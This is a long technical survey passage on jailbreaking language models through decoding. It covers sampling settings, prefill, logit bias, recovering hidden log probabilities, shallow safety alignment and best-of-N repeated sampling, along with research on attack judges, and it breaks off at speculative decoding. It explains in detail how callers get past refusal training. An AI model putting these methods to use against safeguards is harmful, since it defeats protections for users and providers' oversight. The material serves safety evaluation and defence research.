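# Fast attacks on language models through decoding, and the access to model outputs they need

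## How a model chooses each token, and what an API lets a caller see or change

A large language model is a program that takes in text and scores every word or part of a word that could come next. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers have found many ways around that training. Most of these attacks work by changing the prompt, the text that goes in. Others leave the prompt unchanged and interfere with decoding, the step that turns the model's scores into words. An attack on decoding needs no clever wording and often little computation, but the attacker must be able to see the scores or change how the software uses them, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Companies that run models for customers through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) decide how much of each kind of access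 to provide.

### From scores to text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that usually contains tens of thousands or more. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a loop. One run of the model over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, a decoding rule picks a token, and the software appends that token to the text. The loop repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit.

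Training shapes the logits but not the decoding rule that then picks each token. Two services could run the same model on the same prompt, get identical logits, and return different text because their decoding rules differ.

Softmax usually comes with an adjustable number, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature stretches the differences between logits and favours the leading token; a higher one shrinks them, and at very high temperatures every token becomes about equally likely.

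Suppose a model is about to answer a request it should refuse, and only two tokens matter. R begins a refusal and has logit 4, and C begins an answer and has logit 0. At T = 1, C has probability 1/(1+e⁴), or about 1.8%, and R has the other 98.2%. At T = 2, the difference between the logits is halved to 2, and C rises to about 11.9%. At T = 0.5, C falls to 0.03%. Adding the same amount to both logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The refusal gap is the difference that matters here. It is the logit of the most likely refusing token minus that of the most likely complying token, at the first position of the answer. In this example it is 4.

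Some APIs return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of these numbers. At T = 1 they are about −0.018 for R and −4.018 for C, and their difference is again 4. A caller who can see both log probabilities can compute the refusal gap without seeing the logits.

Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, always picks the most likely token, so it gives R every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it gives C in about 18 draws out of 1,000. Plain sampling produces poor prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced this problem in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at the bottom of the list. Each has a nearly negligible probability, but their combined probability is high enough that a long passage soon includes nonsense.

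Two common rules cut off that tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They objected to top-k because no single k suits every position, since the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds. Top-p adjusts the number of tokens it keeps at each position.

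Truncation with k = 1 leaves only R, and so does truncation with p = 0.9, because R's probability alone exceeds 0.9. C can be sampled only when p is above 0.982. A setting that somebody chose for fluency may therefore also remove the occasional compliant opening, and a caller who can loosen the setting can bring it back.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. In each round it extends each of them by every possible next token, scores each extension by the probability of the entire text so far, and keeps the best few. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, treats beam search as a generalisation of greedy decoding, which keeps only one text. If beam search keeps two, C is kept after the first round. C is still about 55 times (e⁴) less probable than R, so a text that opens with C scores higher than one that opens with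 R only if the rest of it is more than 55 times as probable as the rest of the other. In open-ended writing beam search tends to produce repetitive text, and chat services generally sample instead.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

The text from which a model first learns includes harmful material, so before release developers give the model safety training, which teaches it to answer harmful requests with refusals. This training raises R over C on such requests but does not necessarily reduce C to zero. Xu and colleagues found that, in open models from 2023, the openings of refusals stayed among the most likely tokens even when an attack had made a compliant opening dominant. The less likely kind of opening usually keeps some probability, and decoding rules act on that remaining probability.

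A jailbreak is any method that makes a model give an answer its safety training taught it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the target of an attack as a system with a configuration, which includes the temperature and the decoding scheme, and counts changes to that configuration as attacks alongside changes to the prompt. A safety measurement therefore applies to a model under the settings tested, and the same model may do better or worse under others.

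Jailbreaks that work through the prompt often involve a search, in which a program tries many candidate prompts, scores them and builds on the best. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG appends a suffix to the request, a short run of tokens that usually reads as gibberish, and tries to raise the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing. At each step, the program computes gradients to estimate how swapping each suffix token for another would change that probability. It then samples a batch of promising swaps, runs the model on each to measure the actual effect, and keeps the best. The standard setup repeats this for 500 steps of 512 queries each. In the R and C example, GCG searches for input text that raises C's logit above R's.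 Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, one suffix worked on 84% of requests that were not used in the search. Suffixes built on open models also worked on GPT-4 for 46.9% of requests, but on Claude 2 for only 2.1%. Those models are now outdated, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still found gradient-guided prompt attacks slow and unreliable, and reported that skilled people routinely do better.

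### How researchers decide that an attack worked

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a list of phrases, another model or a person, and the choice of judge can change the rate a great deal.

Phrase matching counts an attack as a success when the response contains no stock phrases of refusal. It costs nothing and always gives the same verdict on the same response, so *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) could use it as the primary metric for some 215,000 responses, with a model judge as a cross-check. But an answer that doesn't refuse can still be worthless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judges with the median of five human raters on 1,361 responses from models of that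 period. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses 0.484 too high on average. It also ranked 17 jailbreak methods in an order that correlated negatively with the human ranking.

Attacks on decoding make this weakness worse. If an attack suppresses the tokens that begin refusals, it removes the phrases the program searches for, whatever the model writes instead. A high success rate from phrase matching may then reflect little more than the suppression itself.

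Souly and colleagues proposed a judge that asks for more. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with "refused" equal to 0 or 1 and the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a vacuous answer. On the same responses this score came within 0.012 of the human average.

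Models now do most of this judging, and the evidence on their accuracy conflicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the set that included refusals, the best judge was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and matched the human labels on 92.3% of responses. The StrongREJECT rubric reached 89.5%, and HarmBench, a classifier trained only for this task, reached 88.3%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reported a similar 90% for the HarmBench classifier on 596 other responses, but three small general-purpose models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones. Placing one sentence of refusal before an unchanged harmful answer also reversed 39% to 88% of those three models' correct verdicts.

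Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found much worse results. They collected 6,642 human labels on responses to several attacks and found that four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, were only slightly better than chance on average. Much of the gap from the 90% figures probably comes from how they chose the responses. People labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. This test is harsh but relevant, because some attacks generate thousands of responses and keep whichever one a judge flags, so the judge's false alarms inflate the reported rate.

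Human raters serve as the reference in all of these comparisons, but they do not all judge the same thing. Schwinn and colleagues used a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance or higher as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked. Souly and colleagues asked how much a response would help an attacker. A jailbreak that produces willing but wrong answers would therefore score well for compliance but poorly for usefulness to an attacker.

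### What a caller can read, and what a caller can change

Researchers commonly sort attacks by how transparent the target is, from "black-box" to "white-box", but these labels are too coarse for attacks on decoding. Papers disagree about where log probabilities and similar scores belong. In the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) classify attacks that use logits as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places log probabilities in a grey-box tier, and Nasr and colleagues treat output scores as one form of black-box access. The labels also combine different powers, since the grey-box tier covers both reading log probabilities and retraining the model on one's own data.

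It is more useful to list each kind of access separately, with what it lets the caller see or change. Every row below assumes the caller can also write a prompt and read the answer.

| Access | What the caller can read | What the caller can change | In the R and C example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The finished answer | The prompt | Sees R open about 98 answers in 100 |
| Sampling settings | Nothing more | Temperature, top-k, top-p | Moves C's 1.8% up or down |
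| Prefill | Nothing more | The first words of the model's own answer | Writes C in directly |
| Output format | Nothing more | Which tokens can appear at each position | Rules out R if R breaks the format |
| Logit bias | Nothing more | The logits of chosen tokens | Adds to C's 0 or subtracts from R's 4 |
| Top log probabilities | Log probabilities of the likeliest few tokens | Nothing more | Reads −0.018 and −4.018 |
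| Full distribution | The probability of every token | Nothing more | Reads C however low it ranks |
| Weights | All internal values, including gradients | Everything, including the decoding rule | Picks C outright, or retrains the model |

An outsider with an ordinary account has text-only access. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's hosted models with this level of access, using only the returned text and no weights, log probabilities or internal state. Open-weight models give the most access, because anyone can download their parameters and run the decoding step on their own machine, without a provider in between.

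Several of the features in the rows between have everyday uses. Prefill is text that the caller places at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue, and it helps set a style or layout. Format control relies on constrained decoding. At each position, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, such as a data record with the right fields, and the software gives all other tokens zero probability. Logit bias lets a developer keep an unwanted word out of a product's answers. Log probabilities let outside evaluators estimate how often a model would do something without drawing thousands of answers. For example, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* documents a bias of −100 to 100 per token and log probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, though support varies by model.

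A provider can allow prefill without returning log probabilities, or the reverse, so the rows are not successive levels of access. Reading and changing are also less separate than the columns suggest, because a caller can sometimes use one to do the other. For example, a caller who can read the full distribution and also prefill can take over decoding by reading the probabilities, choosing a token such as C, sending it back as the start of the answer, reading the next set of probabilities, and so on.

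The conversion also works in reverse. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a caller can recover any token's log probability using logit bias, greedy decoding and the log probability of the top token alone. In the example, the API reports −0.018 for R and nothing for C. The caller adds a bias to C, checks whether the output switches from R to C, and uses binary search to find the smallest bias that causes the switch. That bias is 4, so C's log probability is −0.018 − 4 = −4.018. A provider that hides every log probability except the top one but still allows logit bias therefore only slows down a caller who wants the rest.

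## Why the first few tokens often decide whether a model refuses

When a caller replaces R with C, the rest of the answer often changes too, because the model predicts every later token from an answer that has already begun to comply.

The probability of a harmful answer that opens with C is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(C | prompt) × p(harmful continuation | prompt, C)

In the R and C example, the first factor is 1.8%. If the second is 90%, the model gives a harmful answer in about 1.6% of draws, and a test would rate it as fairly safe. A caller who writes C removes the first factor, which raises the rate to 90% without any change to the model. If safety training had also lowered the second factor to 2%, the same caller would get a harmful answer in only 2% of draws. The effect of an attack on the first token therefore depends on how far into the answer safety training changes the model's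 behavior.

### Where safety training changes the probabilities

To find out, researchers run a safe and an unsafe model over the same text and compare their probabilities at each position. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, computed it at each position t as

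D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) = Σ P(y | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × log [ P(y | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / Q(y | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

where q is the question, y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the answer so far, P and Q are the probabilities from the safe and the unsafe model, and the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. If an unsafe copy of the example model had its two logits swapped, with R at 0 and C at 4, the divergence at the first position would be about 3.86. If the two copies gave identical probabilities after C, it would be zero from the second position on.

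Real models show a weaker version of this pattern. One comparison used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safe model from 2023, and an unsafe version of it that answered over 95% of malicious questions after further training on harmful questions and answers. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence between the two models was highest at the start and fell along a roughly logarithmic curve. The models also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap grew as the answer got longer. The tokens an unsafe model would choose are therefore often already near the top of the safe model's list, so a modest change to decoding can select them. Zhao and colleagues built on this with an attack that uses small models to steer a large one.

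Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had learned only to continue text. They used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. On harmful answers to these instructions, the chat and base models again diverged much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. This alone is weaker evidence than Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because chat training changes style and helpfulness as well as safety, but Qi and colleagues also experimented with changing the openings.

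The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the Gemma base model, also without safety training, to 85.4%. When their answers were made to begin with a few words of refusal, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the wording of the refusal.

Then they did the reverse and started the Llama chat model's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one. Five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, ten to 51.5%, and forty to only 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first five. With forty tokens, even this old model still avoided a harmful answer about four times in ten.

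Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's focus on the first few tokens to the training data. People who write example answers do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model itself produces, has the same problem. Once nearly all of those answers open with a refusal, the later parts of harmful answers rarely occur, so training rarely penalizes them.

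*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. In ordinary training on example text, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model that sees the start of a refusal can predict much of the rest, so the gradients on later tokens are small. The proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point. In the paper's measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5 the gradient is half its maximum size, so this mechanism would weaken training on later tokens without stopping it.

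Training can make refusal depend less on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model to refuse even after a harmful opening, which cut the success rate of such openings to between 2.8% and 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported that a staged training order nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100.

### Measuring the first decision with the refusal gap

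The refusal gap is the logit of the most likely refusing token minus that of the most likely complying token, both at the first position. It can be computed from one model, whereas the KL divergence requires two, and it concerns the choice that matters most to a caller who can alter decoding. For R and C the gap is 4, so R is about 55 times as probable as C. If the gap is negative, the complying token is more probable.

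*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025; revised October 2026) measured the gap in base and chat versions of three small open models. Both versions received the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench, a standard test set, with the same chat formatting. The last column of the table converts the chat model's gap into a ratio of probabilities at temperature 1.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, chat | Refusing token's lead in the chat model |
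|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | about 330,000 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | about 2.7 million times |

Chat training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model. The size of the gap depends on how each model splits text into tokens and on which tokens the researchers count as refusing or complying, so it can't be used to rank the models by safety. Li and Liu advise comparing gaps only within one model.

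They also checked whether the first token is the right place to measure refusal. On 92.1% to 98.8% of prompts, the first token under greedy decoding was one they had listed in advance as refusing. Most of the other answers began with several tokens of preamble before the refusal, so a measurement at the first token misses the decision.

With a gap of 12.7, a caller sampling answers at temperature 1 would almost never see a complying opening. The gap gives no protection against a caller who can write C into the answer, because it doesn't measure what the model does after C.

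### Following the balance token by token

Later positions matter too. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked them in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* with a method they call Temporal Logit Observability. At every position, they averaged the ten highest logits from a list of complying tokens and subtracted the same average for refusing tokens. The resulting margin is positive when compliance leads, so its sign is opposite to that of the refusal gap. They recorded this margin throughout 720 answers to harmful requests from four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, under three attacks: GCG, a fixed prompt template, and a conversation that builds up misleading context over several turns.

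Two attacks with similar success rates worked differently. The template attack succeeded on 55.0% of requests to Llama, and GCG succeeded on 56.7% of requests to Mistral. Park and colleagues compared the margins of successful attacks on a scale where 0 is the average for all harmful requests under that attack and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same format. Successful attacks on Llama scored 0.35 before the first token and 0.84 over the course of the answer, while those on Mistral scored 0.30 and −0.17. Unlike Mistral's, Llama's successful answers came to look like harmless ones, mainly as the model wrote them.

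Park and colleagues tried a rule that replaces an answer with a refusal if refusing tokens have not taken the lead within the first five positions. It cut the template attack's success rate on Llama from 55.0% to 8.3%, but GCG's on Mistral only from 56.7% to 53.3%. The average success rate across all twelve combinations of model and attack fell from 39.6% to 13.1%. They report that the rule blocked no plain harmless requests, but it blocked 46.0% of those written in an attack's format. An extra check on the margin before the first token reduced that to 12.6%.

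The margins also show that the first token partly determines whether an attack succeeds, and that the next few tokens contribute too. In 40.0% of failed attacks, compliance led before the first token but refusal led on average over the answer, compared with 7.7% of successful attacks. The margin before the first token separated successes from failures with a score of 0.680, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the margin over the first five tokens raised the score to 0.771.

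These gains are modest. Searching the answers for refusal keywords scored 0.748, and the first five margins scored 0.550 for GCG on Qwen, barely better than chance. The method also needs the logits of all the listed tokens, so the 20 log probabilities per position that some APIs return are not enough.

### When models recover from a bad opening

If the explanation is right, most models should continue a harmful opening that someone else wrote (a prefill), and recent open-weight models generally do. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 of them with 23 kinds of opening on 179 harmful requests. For the large recent models they highlight, the best single kind of opening usually succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests, and trying every kind brought most models close to 100%. Larger models generally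 did no better than smaller ones. These rates count an attack as successful if any of several attempts worked, and a few models were vulnerable even without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests without one when asked repeatedly.

Models refuse less often when the harmful opening is longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' answers with harmful text of increasing length and checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. After 25 tokens of harmful text, refusal rates in the open models they plotted fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Models trained specifically to refuse partway through an answer still refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

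The models could still detect harm, even though they did not act on it during ordinary generation. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier using the internal state at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy.

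*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similar effect of length by directly altering a model's internal state. Adding a signal associated with harm at the prefill positions restored refusal in 86% of cases when the prefill was a very short agreeing opening, but in only 6% to 12% when it was longer and committed the model to detailed help.

Some newer models can still refuse after starting from a short agreeing sentence that someone else wrote. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested three models through their APIs on 100 AdvBench requests. A fixed agreeing sentence produced harmful answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 78% of requests, from DeepSeek V4 Flash on 19% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1%. Sentences written for each request raised the first two figures to 83% and 56%, and left Claude at 1%. A single sentence is a much easier test than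 the 100-token openings that defeated Claude Sonnet 4, so these results don't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 would withstand those too.

Position matters less than the word "shallow" suggests. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. The answer could turn harmful even after many tokens of refusal. They conclude that models tend to continue whatever the most recent text has begun, and that the opening is only the first place where this happens. So a model that reliably refuses for its first hundred tokens could still fail if a caller can edit the answer after that.

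### Whether reasoning first removes the weakness

Many current models reason before they answer. In principle this gives them time to recognise a harmful request before writing the first token of the answer, and there is some evidence that it helps. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning consistently protected against harmful response openings across 32 models, though by only 5.8% against the most misleading kind tested. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted single openings better than its non-reasoning counterpart, but attacks still succeeded on 75% of requests when they tried every kind of opening.

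In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a classifier on the internal state of four open reasoning models at the first reasoning token. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word the model wrote at that position was almost no use for predicting refusal.

They then cut reasoning traces off after the first 20% and generated eight answers from each shortened trace. The eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Whenever it made a model refuse more harmful requests, the model also refused more harmless ones.

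Ri and colleagues point out that an early prediction isn't a fault in itself, because many requests are easy to classify. It also doesn't show that the early reasoning causes the outcome. When Brůna and colleagues gave models harmful reasoning written by another model, the reasoning had almost no effect on its own. Combining it with an answer opening that agreed to the request raised the attack's success rate to as much as 99% on some models. The most likely explanation is that the prompt already inclines a model towards refusing or complying and the model's own reasoning mostly follows, while the start of the answer remains a separate point of attack.

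Training can move the point at which a model decides whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses the request, then writes a token that commits it to a decision, and then replies. The divergence between its safe and unsafe versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and faded afterwards, instead of sitting at the opening. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although the training had also made the reply itself more robust. A caller who can edit this model's output would have reason to target the decision token instead of the first one.

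## Changing the sampling settings and drawing many answers

A caller who can't write C into an answer may still get C by asking again. In the simplest attack on decoding, the caller keeps the request the same, varies the temperature, top-k or top-p, collects an answer under each setting, and uses an automatic scorer to pick the most harmful one. Changing the settings alters the chance that any one answer complies, while drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one does. Changing the settings requires an API that exposes them, but anyone with an ordinary account can ask repeatedly, so a provider that fixes the settings doesn't prevent repeated sampling.

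### How the two changes combine

In the R and C example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moves C from 1.8% to 11.9%. Repetition can do the same work. If each independent answer complies with probability p, the probability that at least one of N answers complies is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each answer has a p = 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 answers succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and 35 answers are enough for an even chance. Seven answers at temperature 1 give the caller about the same chance of success as one answer at temperature 2.

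Drawing more answers can't produce C if truncation has removed it, as top-p at 0.9 does at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers R's probability to 88.1%. If the software applies the temperature before the cutoff, as it usually does, R alone no longer reaches 90%, so top-p also keeps C, and C's probability rises from zero to 11.9%.

A temperature high enough to produce C can also ruin the text that follows it, because it makes every other unlikely token more probable too, at every position. If each position has a 1% risk of a nonsense token, only about 13% of 200-token answers avoid one.

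### The attack from 2023

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack on open models in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. Qi and colleagues re-ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024. For each request, they generated one answer at each of 20 temperatures, 9 values of top-k and 20 values of top-p, then used a scorer to choose among the 49 answers. The attack succeeded on 84.3% of requests in MaliciousInstruct, the test set from the original study, but on 54.9% of requests in HEx-PHI.

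These results are dated, since the model is from 2023, but they fit the account of shallow safety training. After Qi and colleagues trained the same model to refuse even after a harmful opening, the attack succeeded on 1.0% and 11.3% of the two sets.

Neither experiment shows how much changing the settings contributed. In the R and C example, a caller who drew 49 answers at temperature 1, without changing any setting, would have a 59% chance of seeing C at least once.

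### Settings against number of tries

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) kept the settings fixed and varied only the number of answers per request. They sent 50 AdvBench requests, unchanged, to Llama-2-7B-Chat at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100, the strictest judge found a harmful answer to half of the requests.

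Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, varied both the sampling settings and the number of answers drawn. They sent 100 plain requests from HarmBench, which is both a test set and a classifier, to small open models and sampled without truncation. The table shows the share of requests with at least one answer that a StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. Circuit Breakers is a training defence.

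| Model | Temperature | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0.7 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1.0 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

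Most of the danger in sampling comes from drawing repeated answers. For Llama 3.1, going from one answer to 1,000 at the lower temperature raised the harm rate by 49 points. Raising the temperature added nothing for a single answer and 10 points for 1,000. Greedy decoding was no safer than sampling on one try, with harm rates of 16% for Llama 3.1 and 8% for Gemma.

Above temperature 1, attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded far less often because the text became incoherent. Truncation can prevent that, and newer truncation rules make much higher temperatures usable. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models, with reasoning switched off. Under Llama 3.1's default truncation, 99.97% of its answers at temperature 2 were degenerate, so they switched that model to a newer rule that kept the text readable.

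Refusals did weaken when the text was readable. Of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, 91.9% were still refused in a single sample at temperature 2. With ten samples, the share of these prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal rose from 14.2% at temperature 1 to 28.4% at temperature 2 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 3.2% to 15.6% for Llama 3.1. That share roughly doubled for five of the seven models. These figures overstate the harm, because a non-refusal may be useless and some of the refused prompts were harmless.

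### When a higher temperature doesn't help

Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of R and C closer together, so it helps the attacker only when R is more likely than C. If a prompt has already raised C's logit to 4 above R's, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers C's probability from 98.2% to 88.1%.

Temperature made little difference in some studies of other attacks. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) manipulated the prompt to attack models that reason about safety before answering, mainly OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Their best attacks succeeded on more than 90% of requests under greedy decoding, which may be why temperatures from 0 to 1.6 changed the results only marginally. This result doesn't show how temperature affects plain requests, which those models almost always refused. *Jailbroken* (2023) similarly found that its jailbreak prompts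 worked about as well on GPT-4, now long outdated, at temperature 1 as under greedy decoding.

On plain requests, a higher temperature can make refusal less predictable without making compliance more common. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict changed between runs for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some of the higher-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as compliance.

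Most prompts in that study got the same verdict every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89.3% of them unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the self-harm requests. An attacker who relies on repetition will do best on requests where the model's training left it unclear whether to refuse.

### Predicting what a thousand tries will do

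The formula for repeated draws applies to each request separately. Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 12% of Beyer and colleagues' requests on the first try. If every request had carried a 12% risk, ten tries would have produced harmful answers to 72% of them, but the observed figure was 31%. Some requests succeed almost at once and others hardly ever, so the average risk on one try poorly predicts the success rate over many tries.

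Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, describe how the risk per try varies across requests. For large N, the share of requests broken within N tries is then approximately

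S(N) ≈ 1 − c × N^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The share that survives falls as a power of N. A small α means that many requests have a risk close to zero, and success then climbs slowly. An evaluator who has measured n tries can replace the constant c with that measurement:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

With 100 tries per request, this version predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. Beyer and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 at temperature 1 follow the same pattern. About 65% of the requests still unbroken after 10 answers remained unbroken after 100, and about 65% of those remained unbroken after 1,000.

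Feng and colleagues mostly studied attacks that also vary the prompt. The best known is Best-of-N Jailbreaking (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which makes random changes to the prompt, such as scrambled words and odd capitals, and draws one answer for each of up to 10,000 versions. It needs no control over decoding. Against GPT-4.1-mini, these changes did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first try but did better by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one try per request can therefore rank attacks, and models, in the wrong order.

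### How many of the successes are real

A judge's false alarms also add up over many answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and each request gets 100 answers, it will flag at least one answer on 63% of requests, even if the model never complies.

When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers per request from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the measured success rate depended heavily on how the answers were judged. It was 100% with phrase matching, 80% with Huang and colleagues' 2023 classifier, 50% with a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions, and about 42% by one author's informal reading. Some answers that passed the weaker checks were incoherent text containing words from the request. Success rates based on the 2023 classifier alone may therefore be far too high, although even 42% is well above the 0% suggested by a single answer per request.

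Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that their judge had flagged, drawn from prompt attacks on all their models. The people agreed with the judge on 59% of flagged greedy answers and on 54% of cases where it had flagged only one answer out of many. Correcting for these errors lowered success rates by as much as 14 points for a single answer, but by no more than 3 points for 50 answers, because most successful runs contained several flagged answers. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes on different answers are independent. A judge that wrongly flags one answer will probably also wrongly flag similar answers to the same request, so the true reduction is likely to be larger.

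### Whether the server's own decoding choices matter

The server makes some decoding choices. Many servers save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one forward pass. A draft model with poor safety training might seem able to insert C into the answer.

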